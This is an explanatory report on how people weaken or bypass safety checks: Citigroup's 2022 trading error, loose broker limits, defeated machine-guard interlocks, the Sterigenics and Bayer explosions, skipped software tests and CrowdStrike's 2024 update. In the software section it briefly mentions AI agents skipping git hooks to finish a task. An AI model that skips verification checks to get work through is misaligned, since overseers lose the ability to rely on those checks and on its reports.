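The override did not affect hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot dismiss. Citigroup had two that applied here, a maximum of $2 billion and a maximum of 200 million shares for each stock in the basket. They stopped 58 orders. The rest went to Citigroup's automated trading system, which had further controls:

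| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The system was spreading the orders over the day, so only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the basket at 09:10. Meanwhile, a European share index had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

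Monitoring staff did not catch the problem. The people who normally monitored these orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and that team did not email the covering desk until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Neither regulator attributes the accident to pressure for speed. The trader may have been hurrying to offset the client's trade, but the regulators do not say so.

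The PRA found that Citigroup's checks had been weakening for years. In March 2020, when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, staff loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. They raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. On another system, traders changed a limit on order size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

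The clearest case of deliberate removal came in January 2021, when the business asked its technology team to switch off checks in an order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled three other controls, including one that blocked duplicate orders. That May, the router generated more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. The PRA gives redundancy as the only reason for the request, though removing redundant checks might well save time.

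### Warnings and hard limits

Of the 711 warnings, 65 concerned hard blocks and the other 646 were soft warnings that the trader could dismiss. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, and the soft warnings stopped none of it.

Firms still have a reason to use soft warnings, because an unusually large order may be genuine. If a hard limit blocks such an order, the desk must either wait for someone to change the limit or lose the trade. A hard limit therefore has to be higher than any order the desk would normally place. A soft warning can be set much closer to the size of everyday orders, because a false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss.

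Citigroup's London desk had a soft warning for baskets above $100 million but no hard limit on a basket's total value. Its New York desk had used a hard limit since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion at the time of the accident. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole $444 billion basket. Citigroup added it there eleven days after the accident, and the FCA does not explain the nine-year delay.

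The $4 billion limit on a basket's total value would not catch every serious mistake. If the trader had multiplied the intended order by 50, the basket would have come to $2.9 billion, and the limit would not have blocked it. For mistakes of that size, the soft warning is the main protection, and it works only if people pay attention to it.

Citigroup's traders had little reason to pay attention to pop-up warnings. After a smaller accident in November 2020, a trader who had closed the same kind of pop-up said it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had reported that August that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. On the day of the accident, the one warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only that the figure was unavailable.

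A clearer layout would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The second pop-up showed a single total, $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader accepted it. Users of coding agents can fall into the same habit of approving whatever prompt appears. Goldman's circuit breakers had a related weakness, because they stopped orders automatically but in practice one employee could restart the flow alone. They were therefore only as reliable as that person's judgement.

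### Limits too high to stop anything

A limit that nobody can override still won't catch ordinary mistakes if it is set too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day. A single order could have equalled about three months of normal trading without triggering the check. Some of Merrill's limits were as high as 25 million shares, and the firm cut those to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

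Merrill's mistaken orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013 it used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, the limits on most of Merrill's institutional orders started at 5 million shares, about 13 times the size of that order.

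Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of these limits. Neither account gives their reasons, though they may have wanted to avoid blocking customers' orders. Merrill's periodic reviews found that the controls were working as expected. The controls would have blocked an order above the limit, but the reviewers did not ask whether the limits were low enough to be useful. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the market access rule and slightly more than Knight's $12 million.

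The same faults appear in a 2026 settlement between the exchange Nasdaq Texas and a broker. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* identifies the broker as TD Securities, which had taken over another broker, Cowen. One of the firm's checks compared each order with the stock's average daily volume, but the threshold was 500%, so an order five times a normal day's trading could pass. The firm later lowered the threshold to 30%. Until July 2025 it also had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft warnings.

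Cowen already knew about both problems, having settled with four other self-regulatory bodies over them in September 2023. It told those bodies that it had fixed the faults or was fixing them, but FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that it had not fixed them. The fine was $85,000, or $225,000 including a related case.

A well-chosen limit can also fail if some orders never reach it. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker whose system paused customers' orders above 40% of a stock's average daily volume but exempted orders that stayed inside the firm. From September 2020 to January 2023, a coding error exempted one trading strategy even though its orders went to public exchanges. The error came to light when an order to sell 140,000 shares, nearly four times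 the stock's average daily volume, pushed the price from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute. The order was worth about $18,000 at the original price, so a limit based on dollar value would probably have missed it too.

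## Interlocks defeated on factory machines and in chemical plants

Factory operators who disable a guard are usually the people it protects, because they work beside the moving parts, whereas the people who weakened checks in the trading cases were rarely the ones protected by them. German safety specialists estimate that people defeat the safeguards on more than a quarter of machines, either permanently or for certain tasks. Speed is the most common reason, but many operators can't see their work properly through the guard, or can't do a task at all while it is shut. Speed also played a part in two explosions at US plants that handled dangerous chemicals, where staff skipped safeguards without realising how much danger they were in.

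### How people defeat a guard interlock

A typical interlocked guard is a door with a switch on the machine's frame and a shaped metal tongue, the actuator, on the door. Closing the door pushes the actuator into the switch, which completes an electrical circuit and lets the machine run. Opening the door breaks the circuit and stops the machine. If the machine stops slowly, a lock may also hold the door shut until the parts are still. A broken wire normally has the same effect as an open door, so the system is fail-closed.

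Safety engineers say a safeguard has been "defeated" when someone makes it ineffective by any means. People usually do this by putting a spare or detached actuator into the switch, wiring around the switch, or removing the switch or the whole guard. A few change the machine's software. With a spare actuator or bypass wiring in place, the control system still checks the door before every start, but it registers the door as shut even when it is open.

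### How common it is

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's accident insurers. According to the full German report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, 940 people completed a general questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other participants in training courses. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices on machines in metalworking firms were permanently or temporarily out of action. Safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third.

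Later accounts disagree about what the 37% refers to. A press release from DGUV applies it to stationary industrial machines, but the report counts devices. Ralf Apfeld, the study's first author, also wrote of devices in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). One machine can have several devices, so the percentage of machines affected may be different. If ten machines have three devices each and 11 of the 30 devices are out of action, 37% of the devices are affected, but anywhere from four to all ten machines could be.

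The figure is also an average of opinions. The researchers considered inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms, but they thought the work would paralyse the insurers for years.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey, run by DGUV's research institute between 2020 and 2022, that did ask about machines. Its 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that people defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This does not show a fall from 37%, because the newer survey covered many more industries and counted something different. For wood and metalworking firms alone, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had become more common. The institute recruited respondents through trade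 fairs, seminars and social media, so people with a particular interest in the problem may be over-represented.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards and cites the survey as its source. But the survey asked only whether an accident or near miss had ever happened, so it could not have produced a yearly total. German accident statistics did not identify injuries caused by defeated safeguards either when Apfeld and colleagues did their study. The figure is best treated as a rough guess, probably made by applying an expert estimate to the total number of machine accidents. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) reports one such estimate, in which experts attribute just over a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards.

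Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory studied computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools for the national safety regulator. A trade-news summary, *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), reports that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating the interlocks as normal. The researchers interviewed people at only a few small and medium-sized companies, so the findings help to explain the practice but cannot show how common it is nationally.

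Managers often know that safeguards are being defeated. In the newer German survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of it, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rate, which seems to be the share of respondents who knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, was also about twice as high (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance may well encourage the practice, but company size could explain part of the difference. Managers in firms with fewer than 50 employees were more likely to know about defeated safeguards, and those firms had a higher share of affected machines (37.1%, against 23.1% in large companies).

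### How much of it is about speed

The 2006 study has the best figures on motive. In answers to an open question about why people defeat safeguards, 22% of the reasons concerned saving time, 14% pressure of time or performance, and 7% higher production, so 43% related to speed or output. However, most respondents were safety experts explaining other people's behaviour.

The researchers also collected details of 202 machines with defeated safeguards, mostly from inspectors who spoke to staff on site. About a quarter of the answers on how this benefited the operator mentioned faster work or higher output, 8% mentioned quicker fault clearing and 7% quicker setup. If these were all separate answers, speed would account for about 40%, close to the general survey's figure. The other main benefit was a better view of the work, although its share is about a quarter in one part of the report and 12%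 in another. About 9% of answers were that the work could not be done otherwise.

Respondents also rated how much each safeguard got in the way, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). The average score was 2.6 for restricted view and 2.01 for slower work. The British researchers likewise found that poor visibility and awkwardly shaped parts were among the main reasons for defeating interlocks. Some people they spoke to thought the guards were there mainly to protect the manufacturer from legal claims.

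On many machines, the operator had no safe way to do the job. Of the 202 machines in the German sample, 100 had safeguards defeated during automatic production, and 60 of those lacked a safe arrangement for the manual work that production required. For setup and other special tasks, 63 of 82 machines lacked one. Operators might defeat the guards on such machines whether or not they were under pressure for output. Cases where people avoided an available safe method are better evidence of whether speed was the motive. In automatic production there were 40 machines of this kind. Twelve were computer-controlled lathes or milling machines, and slower work was a complaint at seven of those 12.

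In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks that most often led people to defeat safeguards. Just over half named setup, and just over half named repair. The survey had no question about motives. During these tasks the machine is producing nothing and somebody needs to look closely at it, so it is hard to tell whether people defeat safeguards to work faster or to see better.

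In the 2006 study, 69% of the changes made to defeat a guard for a particular task remained in place when automatic production resumed, although respondents thought 90% could be reversed quickly. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.53 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to experience, since operators had worked on these machines many times without being hurt. However, 27 accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on the 202 machines, and defeating the guards was not necessarily the only cause.

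### Measuring the temptation

If a guard makes a job slow or impossible, a stronger switch only partly solves the problem. Apfeld and colleagues warned that people would find another way to defeat the switch as long as they could not run the machine without doing so. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, also blames most cases of defeated protection on its poor design.

The research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) publishes a scheme for assessing the incentive to defeat a safeguard. The assessor lists every task people need to do at the machine, including setup, fault clearing and cleaning, along with the operating modes available for each. The assessor then asks whether each task is possible with the safeguard working, and what the operator would gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view, less effort or fewer interruptions. The incentive is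 strongest when a task is impossible with the safeguard working.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, includes a similar assessment in an annex. Designers first try to remove the incentive. If some incentive remains, they make the interlock harder to defeat, for example by hiding the switch or using a coded actuator. They can also program the control system to look for implausible signals, such as one indicating that a door stayed closed throughout a job that requires opening it. ISO 14119 replaced EN 1088, which already required that nobody could defeat an interlock by hand or with a readily available object such as a coin or screw.

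Take "touching off" on a lathe, where the operator moves a tool towards a rotating workpiece until it just scratches the surface, in order to find its exact position. The 2006 researchers found that the speed allowed in setup mode was too low for this on some automatic lathes, so people did it in automatic mode with the guard defeated. The times in this example are invented:

| | Guard working | Guard defeated |
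|---|---|---|
| Can the operator work at the right speed? | Only with the door shut | Yes, with the door open |
| View of the tool | Poor | Good |
| Interruptions | Stop, open the door, inspect, shut it, restart | None |
| Time per adjustment | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |

With 30 adjustments in a shift, defeating the guard saves 12.5 minutes. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average in the German study, so the operator would recover that time on the first day. The assessment would show a strong incentive even without the time saving, because the operator can see the tool much better with the guard defeated.

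A better setup mode might let the spindle turn at a suitable but limited speed with the door open, as long as the operator holds down an enabling button. The operator could then see the tool and finish the job without defeating the interlock, though with less protection than a closed door provides. A mode intended for a few difficult tasks can also become the normal way to run the machine. Apfeld and colleagues supported special modes in some cases, but warned that people often misused a "process observation" mode where machines had one.

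### Sterigenics, Ontario, California, 2004

Chemical plants use interlocks to control the order of operations as well as to keep people away from machinery. *Sterigenics* (2006), an investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a plant where staff skipped a step to save time.

Sterigenics sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that can explode at concentrations above 2.6% in air. During treatment, the gas made up about 40% of the atmosphere in the chamber. A pump then removed roughly 60% of it, and repeated washes with nitrogen or air removed most of the rest. It was safe to open the door a few inches only after these washes. Opening the door also opened a vent leading to a pollution-control unit with an open flame.

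Early on 19 August 2004, the control system reported a fault in the gas supply to one chamber. Operators removed the products, and maintenance technicians tested the empty chamber. A small test went well, so they ran a final calibration cycle with 125 pounds of gas. They found no fault and were "eager to get the chamber back on line", according to the CSB. They asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the gas washes.

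The supervisor agreed and told a technician the password needed to change the sequence. When the technician opened the door, the chamber still held about 50 pounds of ethylene oxide. The CSB estimated its concentration at 18%, about seven times the lowest explosive concentration. Gas reached the flame and ignited, and the fire travelled back to the chamber and set off an explosion. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, and the plant was out of operation for nine months.

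The supervisor therefore authorised the override, and the wish to restart production quickly is on record. But the technicians and the supervisor also believed that the washes were unnecessary, because they thought the washes removed gas absorbed by the products and this chamber held no products. Of the ten people the CSB interviewed, only managers and senior engineers understood that an empty chamber needed washing too. Saving time gave the technicians a reason to ask for the override, but they probably would not have asked if they had known the gas was still there.

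The technicians did need the password from someone senior to change the cycle. Senior managers had assumed the supervisor knew enough to make such decisions alone, but he had joined after a 1997 training session that warned staff never to skip the washes. Even that session had not specifically mentioned empty chambers.

A gas sensor could have revealed the mistake. The chamber had pressure sensors but none that measured ethylene oxide concentration, although federal safety researchers and the National Fire Protection Association had recommended monitoring it. In 1997, another of the company's plants had an explosion after an operator opened the wrong chamber. The company's investigators then called for chamber monitoring at all its sites. Managers at Ontario thought a similar accident was impossible there because their chambers were automated.

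### Bayer CropScience, Institute, West Virginia, 2008

At Bayer, people had disabled two interlocks for different reasons. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the restart, after a long shutdown, of a unit that made the insecticide methomyl. Bayer had replaced the unit's control system and its residue treater, a vessel that broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent.

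Methomyl releases heat as it decomposes. The residue treater was safe only if the solvent was already at about 135 °C, so that methomyl decomposed as it arrived and didn't build up. One interlock blocked the feed when the vessel was too cold, and another blocked it when liquid was not circulating. The operating instructions also required staff to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before feeding in methomyl.

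On 28 August 2008, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel at about 4 a.m. The circulation pump did not start until the evening, when the liquid was at 60 to 65 °C. The methomyl that had built up then began to decompose, and the temperature rose out of control. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. Two workers died and eight people needed treatment for injuries or possible chemical exposure.

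Operators had disabled the temperature interlock, as some of them habitually did at start-up. The vessel's heater could not quite reach the required temperature, so they would start the feed about five degrees early and let the heat from the reaction warm the liquid the rest of the way. This usually worked, but on the day of the accident the liquid was at least 70 degrees too cold. If Bayer had repaired the heater, or safely lowered the interlock's threshold by a few degrees, the operators would not have needed to disable the interlock. The lower threshold would still have blocked the feed that morning.

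The programmers working on the new control system had left the circulation interlock disabled. The CSB does not suggest that they did so to speed up the restart. Staff could not tell investigators who had decided to feed the empty, cold vessel. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had abolished the first-line supervisor post in each unit, and the experienced operator who advised each team normally worked only during the day.

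It is also unclear how the operators got past the access controls. One part of the CSB's report says that the temperature interlock was password-protected and that operators did not have the password for such changes. Another part attributes the bypass to a lack of password protection on the new system. Either way, the plant's procedure for approving technical changes did not stop them.

There was pressure to restart, though operations staff said management had not set a deadline. Bayer used methomyl to make another insecticide, Larvin, and stocks were running low as demand for Larvin grew. According to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, investigators concluded that the company had restarted too early because of pressure to resume production. In EHS Today's *CSB*, the agency's chair similarly linked the unsafe start-up to the company's wish to resume making a key product.

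That evidence explains the rushed restart better than it explains either disabled interlock. The operators' habit came from a weak heater, and they had a further reason to think skipping steps was safe. The wrong mixture of solvents had kept the methomyl dissolved, so a centrifuge that should have held crystals was empty, and the operators assumed the unit had not yet made any methomyl. Laboratory results showed methomyl at up to eight times the normal limit in the liquid leaving the centrifuge, but the staff were busy with equipment faults and did not review them.

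Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis missed the problem because the team assumed the interlocks would always be on. The CSB later asked the company to examine the risk of people deliberately disabling safeguards, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017).

### Disabling an interlock safely

Plants sometimes have good reasons to disable an interlock. An engineer may need to test a sensor, for example, or a pump may be unable to start while a low-flow interlock is active. Process engineers call this a bypass, even if it switches the interlock off for everyone. A well-run plant normally controls it in four ways:

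- A permit states which interlock is affected and why, and someone who understands the hazard must approve it.
- A time limit sets when the interlock must be working again.
- A log lets the next shift see what is disabled.
- Substitute protection covers the same danger in the meantime, such as a person who watches the temperature and can stop the process.

Risk depends heavily on how long an interlock stays disabled. Suppose an interlock fails on 1% of the occasions when it is needed. Disabling it for eight hours a year, with no substitute, raises the average chance of failure to about 1.1%. If somebody forgets to restore it for 30 days, the average rises to about 9%. The true increase could be larger, because plants often disable interlocks during start-up, when dangerous conditions are more likely.

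At Sterigenics, a permit signed by the same supervisor might have made no difference, because he shared the technicians' mistake. Measuring the gas before anyone opened the door would have been much more useful. The CSB also told the company to train password holders well enough to make safe decisions. At Bayer, checking a log before start-up could have revealed that the circulation interlock was disabled. It might also have revealed that operators habitually bypassed the temperature interlock, and so led to the faulty heater, but only if they had recorded the bypasses.

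Access controls help enforce such procedures. A US standard that the CSB cites in the Bayer investigation requires a key lock or password on bypass switches. A password did not stop the technicians at Sterigenics, because they had permission and knew the correct one.

The evidence that managed bypasses prevent accidents is much weaker than the case for using them. Neither CSB investigation compares plants with and without permits, and the German surveys did not test these procedures. Bayer's audits show how slowly a company can act on safety problems it has already found. A 2005 corporate audit of the methomyl unit found 17 compliance issues, including poor tracking of corrective actions. A 2007 internal review found that the tracking problems remained. When the vessel exploded in 2008, some actions from that review were more than nine months overdue, including a revision of the unit's operating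 instructions.

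## Tests and staged releases skipped in software delivery

Software developers can often skip a check by adding a few characters to a command or a message. Many of these skips leave a record, so researchers can count some of them. In 392 open-source projects, developers explicitly skipped the automatic tests for an average of 0.45% of changes, and most of those changes were unlikely to break anything. The much larger failures at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 had a different origin. Both companies released new software gradually but sent some configuration updates to every machine at once, so a bad update could spread everywhere before anyone noticed the fault.

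### Where a change can miss a check

A developer edits code on their own computer and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes. Git, the program most teams use to keep these records, can run a script called a hook before it accepts the commit, for example to test the code or search it for passwords. The developer then sends the commit to a shared repository, where CI builds and tests the software. Colleagues review the change, and someone merges it into the main version. Finally, the company releases it, often to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Such a staged release works as a pre-execution check for every machine except the first few.

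| Stage | How people skip the check | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Local hook | An option on the commit command, or never installing the hook | None in the shared history |
| CI run | A tag in the commit message, or a condition in the CI configuration | The tag or the configuration file |
| Single test | A label that disables the test or makes it optional | The label in the code or configuration |
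| Review and merge | An administrator merges without approval or despite a failure | The hosting service's records |
| Staged release | A faster route that reaches every machine at once | Deployment logs inside the company |

Skipped hooks are the hardest to count. Git's "no-verify" option makes a commit without running the usual hook, and the commit looks the same as any other. Git also doesn't copy hooks when it clones a repository, so some developers may never have installed them. A project's history therefore can't reliably show how often people, or AI agents trying to finish a task, skip hooks. That rate would have to come from surveys or from monitoring developers' machines. This missing data matters less where CI repeats the same tests later.

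Sun, Friberg and Staron (2025), in *"Good" and "Bad" Failures in Industrial CI/CD*, spoke to eight practitioners at four companies and concluded that the consequences of a failure change at two points, the merge and the release. A failure before the merge mostly delays one developer, while a failure afterwards can hold up a whole team. Most of the waiting happens before the merge. In one company's data for 2024, checks ran about 15 times as often before merging as after, and they failed more often. Even so, the practitioners were reluctant to skip builds or tests before the merge unless a tool could give a trustworthy explanation for each skip. Eight people are too few to represent the industry, but their caution fits the low rates of skipping in open-source projects.

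### Skipping CI on purpose

Travis CI, a service that many open-source projects used in the 2010s, skips a commit's tests if the commit message contains "skip ci" in square brackets. Abdalkareem, Mujahid and colleagues searched the histories of 392 Java projects for this tag in *Which Commits Can Be CI Skipped?* (2018). Only 58 projects had used it. In those projects, developers skipped tests on an average of 3.06% of commits, though the median was 0.48%.

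The researchers then examined all 1,813 skipped commits by hand:

| What the commit changed | Share of skipped commits |
|---|---|
| Documentation and other non-code files | 52.0% |
| Version number, before a release | 15.1% |
| Comments in the code | 6.0% |
| Project metadata | 3.8% |
| Layout of the code | 1.2% |
| Source code | 10.5% |
| Build configuration | 6.2% |
| Tests | 1.0% |
| Other or unclear | 10.5% |

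The shares add up to more than 100% because one commit can contain several kinds of change. CI exists to check changes to source code, build configuration and tests, and at most 321 of the skipped commits contained any. The projects had about 610,000 commits in total after they adopted Travis CI, so developers used the tag to skip CI on such a change in at most about one in 1,900 commits. Some of those changes were also trivial, such as a spelling correction in an error message.

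Developers also left many unnecessary checks running. Abdalkareem and colleagues wrote rules to recognise the first five kinds of change in the table and applied them to 193,833 past builds. On average, the rules classed 18% of a project's builds as unnecessary. Skipping them would have saved a mean of 917 minutes per project and a median of 251. The estimate seems to count only builds that passed. A tool deciding in advance would also skip some builds that would have failed, though a change to a help file is unlikely to have caused those failures. Weeraddana (2025), in *Tacit Inefficiencies and Barriers in Continuous Integration*, also describes builds wasted on updates to libraries the project doesn't use.

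The best evidence on motive is a small survey by Abdalkareem and colleagues, who emailed 512 developers and received 40 replies. Asked why people skipped CI, 44% of those who answered said they expected the result to stay the same, 36% wanted to save time and 28% wanted to save computing resources, with some giving more than one reason. Saving time often meant avoiding a wait of half an hour or more, or leaving the queue free for colleagues. One developer described something closer to pressure, skipping CI "when something is broken and skipping CI will (probably) fix things faster". Another never skipped it on their main projects, which required a passing build before any merge, even for documentation.

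Projects varied widely around the low average. To test their rules, the researchers looked for other projects where developers had skipped more than 10% of commits, and found ten. These projects skipped 32% on average, and one skipped 69%. Travis CI offered every project the same option, so the variation probably comes from local habits, the kind of work each project does, or developers not knowing that the tag exists.

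Teams can also write a permanent skip into the CI configuration, so that no tag is needed. Yin, Kashiwa and colleagues, in *Developer-Applied Accelerations in Continuous Integration*, catalogued such shortcuts in 2,896 frequently run jobs on CircleCI, another CI service. In one example from Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, a test job stops early and reports success if the name of the branch (the separate line of work that contains the change) begins with "ui/" or "docs/". This is reasonable for changes to the interface or documentation, but the script checks only the branch name, not the files. A developer who changed the core code on a branch whose name began with "docs/" would avoid the job, at least until the merge.

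Yin and colleagues also found shortcuts that depend on which files have changed, or on whether a tool or package is available. If the missing tool is the one that runs the tests, the check is fail-open, meaning the change goes through untested. These shortcuts can remain after the reason for them is gone, because they apply to every later change without anyone having to decide again.

### Rerunning a failed check

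Developers who distrust a failed test can run it again and hope that it passes. They often have good reason to, because "flaky" tests pass or fail at random on the same code and so raise false alarms. In *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, Maipradit, Wang and colleagues studied how people handled such failures in OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project where a reviewer can write "recheck" to repeat the tests without changing the code.

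The study covered 66,932 code reviews from 2012 to 2022, of which 41,868 had at least one failed build. Developers rechecked a failure in 23,086 reviews. That is 55% of the reviews with a failed build, which is the figure given in the abstract, and about 34% of all reviews. Most code reviews contain several versions of a change, and developers rechecked only 26% of the versions that failed.

In 42% of the rechecked versions, the tests eventually passed, and in 24% a single recheck was enough. The other 58% still had a failure after the last attempt, so the extra runs only caused delay. Maipradit and colleagues put the total at 187 years of computing time and nearly 17 years of waiting. OpenStack's guidelines ask developers not to recheck just to see whether a test fails again. Developers who answered the researchers' survey generally knew that rechecks used a lot of resources but ran them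 anyway, perhaps because typing one word is much quicker for them than reading a failure log.

A recheck runs all the tests again, so none are skipped, but it can weaken a check when the software itself has an intermittent fault. Suppose a fault makes a test fail half the time. A single run has a 50% chance of catching it. If the developer reruns the test up to twice and accepts any pass, the fault is caught only if all three runs fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. The OpenStack study did not measure how many of the eventual passes hid a fault of this kind.

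### Ignored tests and broken builds

Developers tired of a failing test can also disable it. Popular Java testing tools let them do this with a short label above the test, and the other tests still run. In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) searched 122,000 commits in 15 open-source Java systems and found 3,111 changes that disabled tests. Developers never re-enabled 41% of the disabled tests, and most stayed disabled for several years. Disabling a test, which many developers think of as temporary, thus often becomes permanent, as with the guards that stayed defeated after a special task was over. Some of the disabled tests were probably wrong or out of date, so the 41% figure doesn't show how much protection the projects lost.

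Teams can also make a failing test optional, so that CI still reports success. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) studied 3.7 million CI jobs from 1,276 open-source projects and found that 12% of passing builds contained a failure that the team had told the system to ignore. OpenStack's "non-voting" tests work the same way. Teams use them for sensible purposes, such as trying out a new test or preparing for an unfinished version of a programming language. However, a manager who looks only at the overall result can't tell whether a test is optional for one of these reasons or because it was failing and the team gave up on it.

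Teams sometimes leave the whole build broken. In *Continuous Integration Theater*, Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019) found that 85% of 1,270 open-source projects had at least one broken build that took more than four days to fix. This figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because one such build in a project's history was enough to count, and very small projects took the longest to fix theirs. But while a build is broken, continuous integration gives much weaker warnings about new mistakes. The result is already "failed" before the next change arrives, so a developer has to read the details to find out whether that change made things worse.

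Merging a change despite a failed check is an override, which is hard to measure accurately. The hosting service may show that a check had failed when the change was merged, but the failure could have come from an optional test, a flaky test or a fault already in the main version. A simple count would therefore overstate how often people knowingly accept a risk. None of these studies establishes how often deadlines were the reason for an override.

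### Predictive test selection at Facebook

The developers in these studies decided for themselves which checks to skip, and mostly never learned what they had missed. Facebook was also short of time, but it measured what it missed by running fewer tests. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company did this.

Facebook kept much of its code in one enormous repository, and its build system recorded which parts depended on which. An obvious way to choose tests is to run every test that depends on the changed files, directly or through other files. But if a developer changes a piece of code that thousands of programs use, this selects a huge number of tests, and almost all of them will pass. Facebook's system added a further step that estimated which ones were likely to fail:

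1. Engineers collected past changes and the results of the tests on each. They reran failed tests several times, so that the model would not learn from flaky results.
2. For every pair of a change and a test, they recorded facts that might help to predict a failure. These included how often people had recently edited the changed files, how often the test had recently failed, and how many steps separated the test from the nearest changed file in the network of dependencies.
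3. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. The model gives each pair a score for how likely the test is to fail.
4. They set a threshold by trying the model on later changes that it had not seen, and counting how many failures it would have missed. Tests that score above the threshold run.

Facebook's system halved the computing cost of testing while still catching more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The company's engineers wrote in an earlier post on their engineering blog that it ran about a third of the tests that depended on the changed code.

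The two catch rates differ because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to alert the developer. If the system had an independent 5% chance of missing each failure, it would miss 5% of faulty changes that break one test, 0.25% of those that break two, and 0.0125% of those that break three. Misses are correlated in practice, because a model that fails to select one test may fail to select similar ones for the same reason. The calculation still shows how a system can skip two-thirds of the tests and miss so few faulty changes.

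The model estimates p, the chance of harm in the rule for when a check is worth running, separately for each test and each change. A developer who skips CI for a documentation edit makes a similar judgement informally. But Facebook knew roughly how many faulty changes its system would miss, and could lower the threshold to run more tests if that number rose. To keep that knowledge current, a company has to run the skipped tests sometimes. Otherwise it gets no new data on them, and its measured catch rate goes out of date.

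Newer work tries to make the method usable by companies with less data. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) relies mainly on the link between each test and the files in a change, and uses the text of the code only as a supplement so that the method works in any programming language. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) considers teams that have no record of past failures. It builds on Facebook's inputs but leaves out data about individual developers, which privacy law and works council rules restrict, and data on which lines each test runs, which takes a lot of effort to set up. It also notes that choosing tests by how often they have failed works well in general but can't pick out a test that is about to fail for the first time.

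### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Tests before a merge cannot find every mistake, so many companies also release software in stages. CrowdStrike released its main software this way, but not some of its updates. Its security program, Falcon, has a component called a sensor on each customer's computer. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

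CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company tested new sensor code extensively, then ran it on its own computers, then gave it to early adopters before offering it to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, consists of data files that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike checked these files with an automatic validator, then sent them out without a staged release. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older sensor version could still receive the newest file.

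At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of this second kind. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had been affected. It took ten days for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online.

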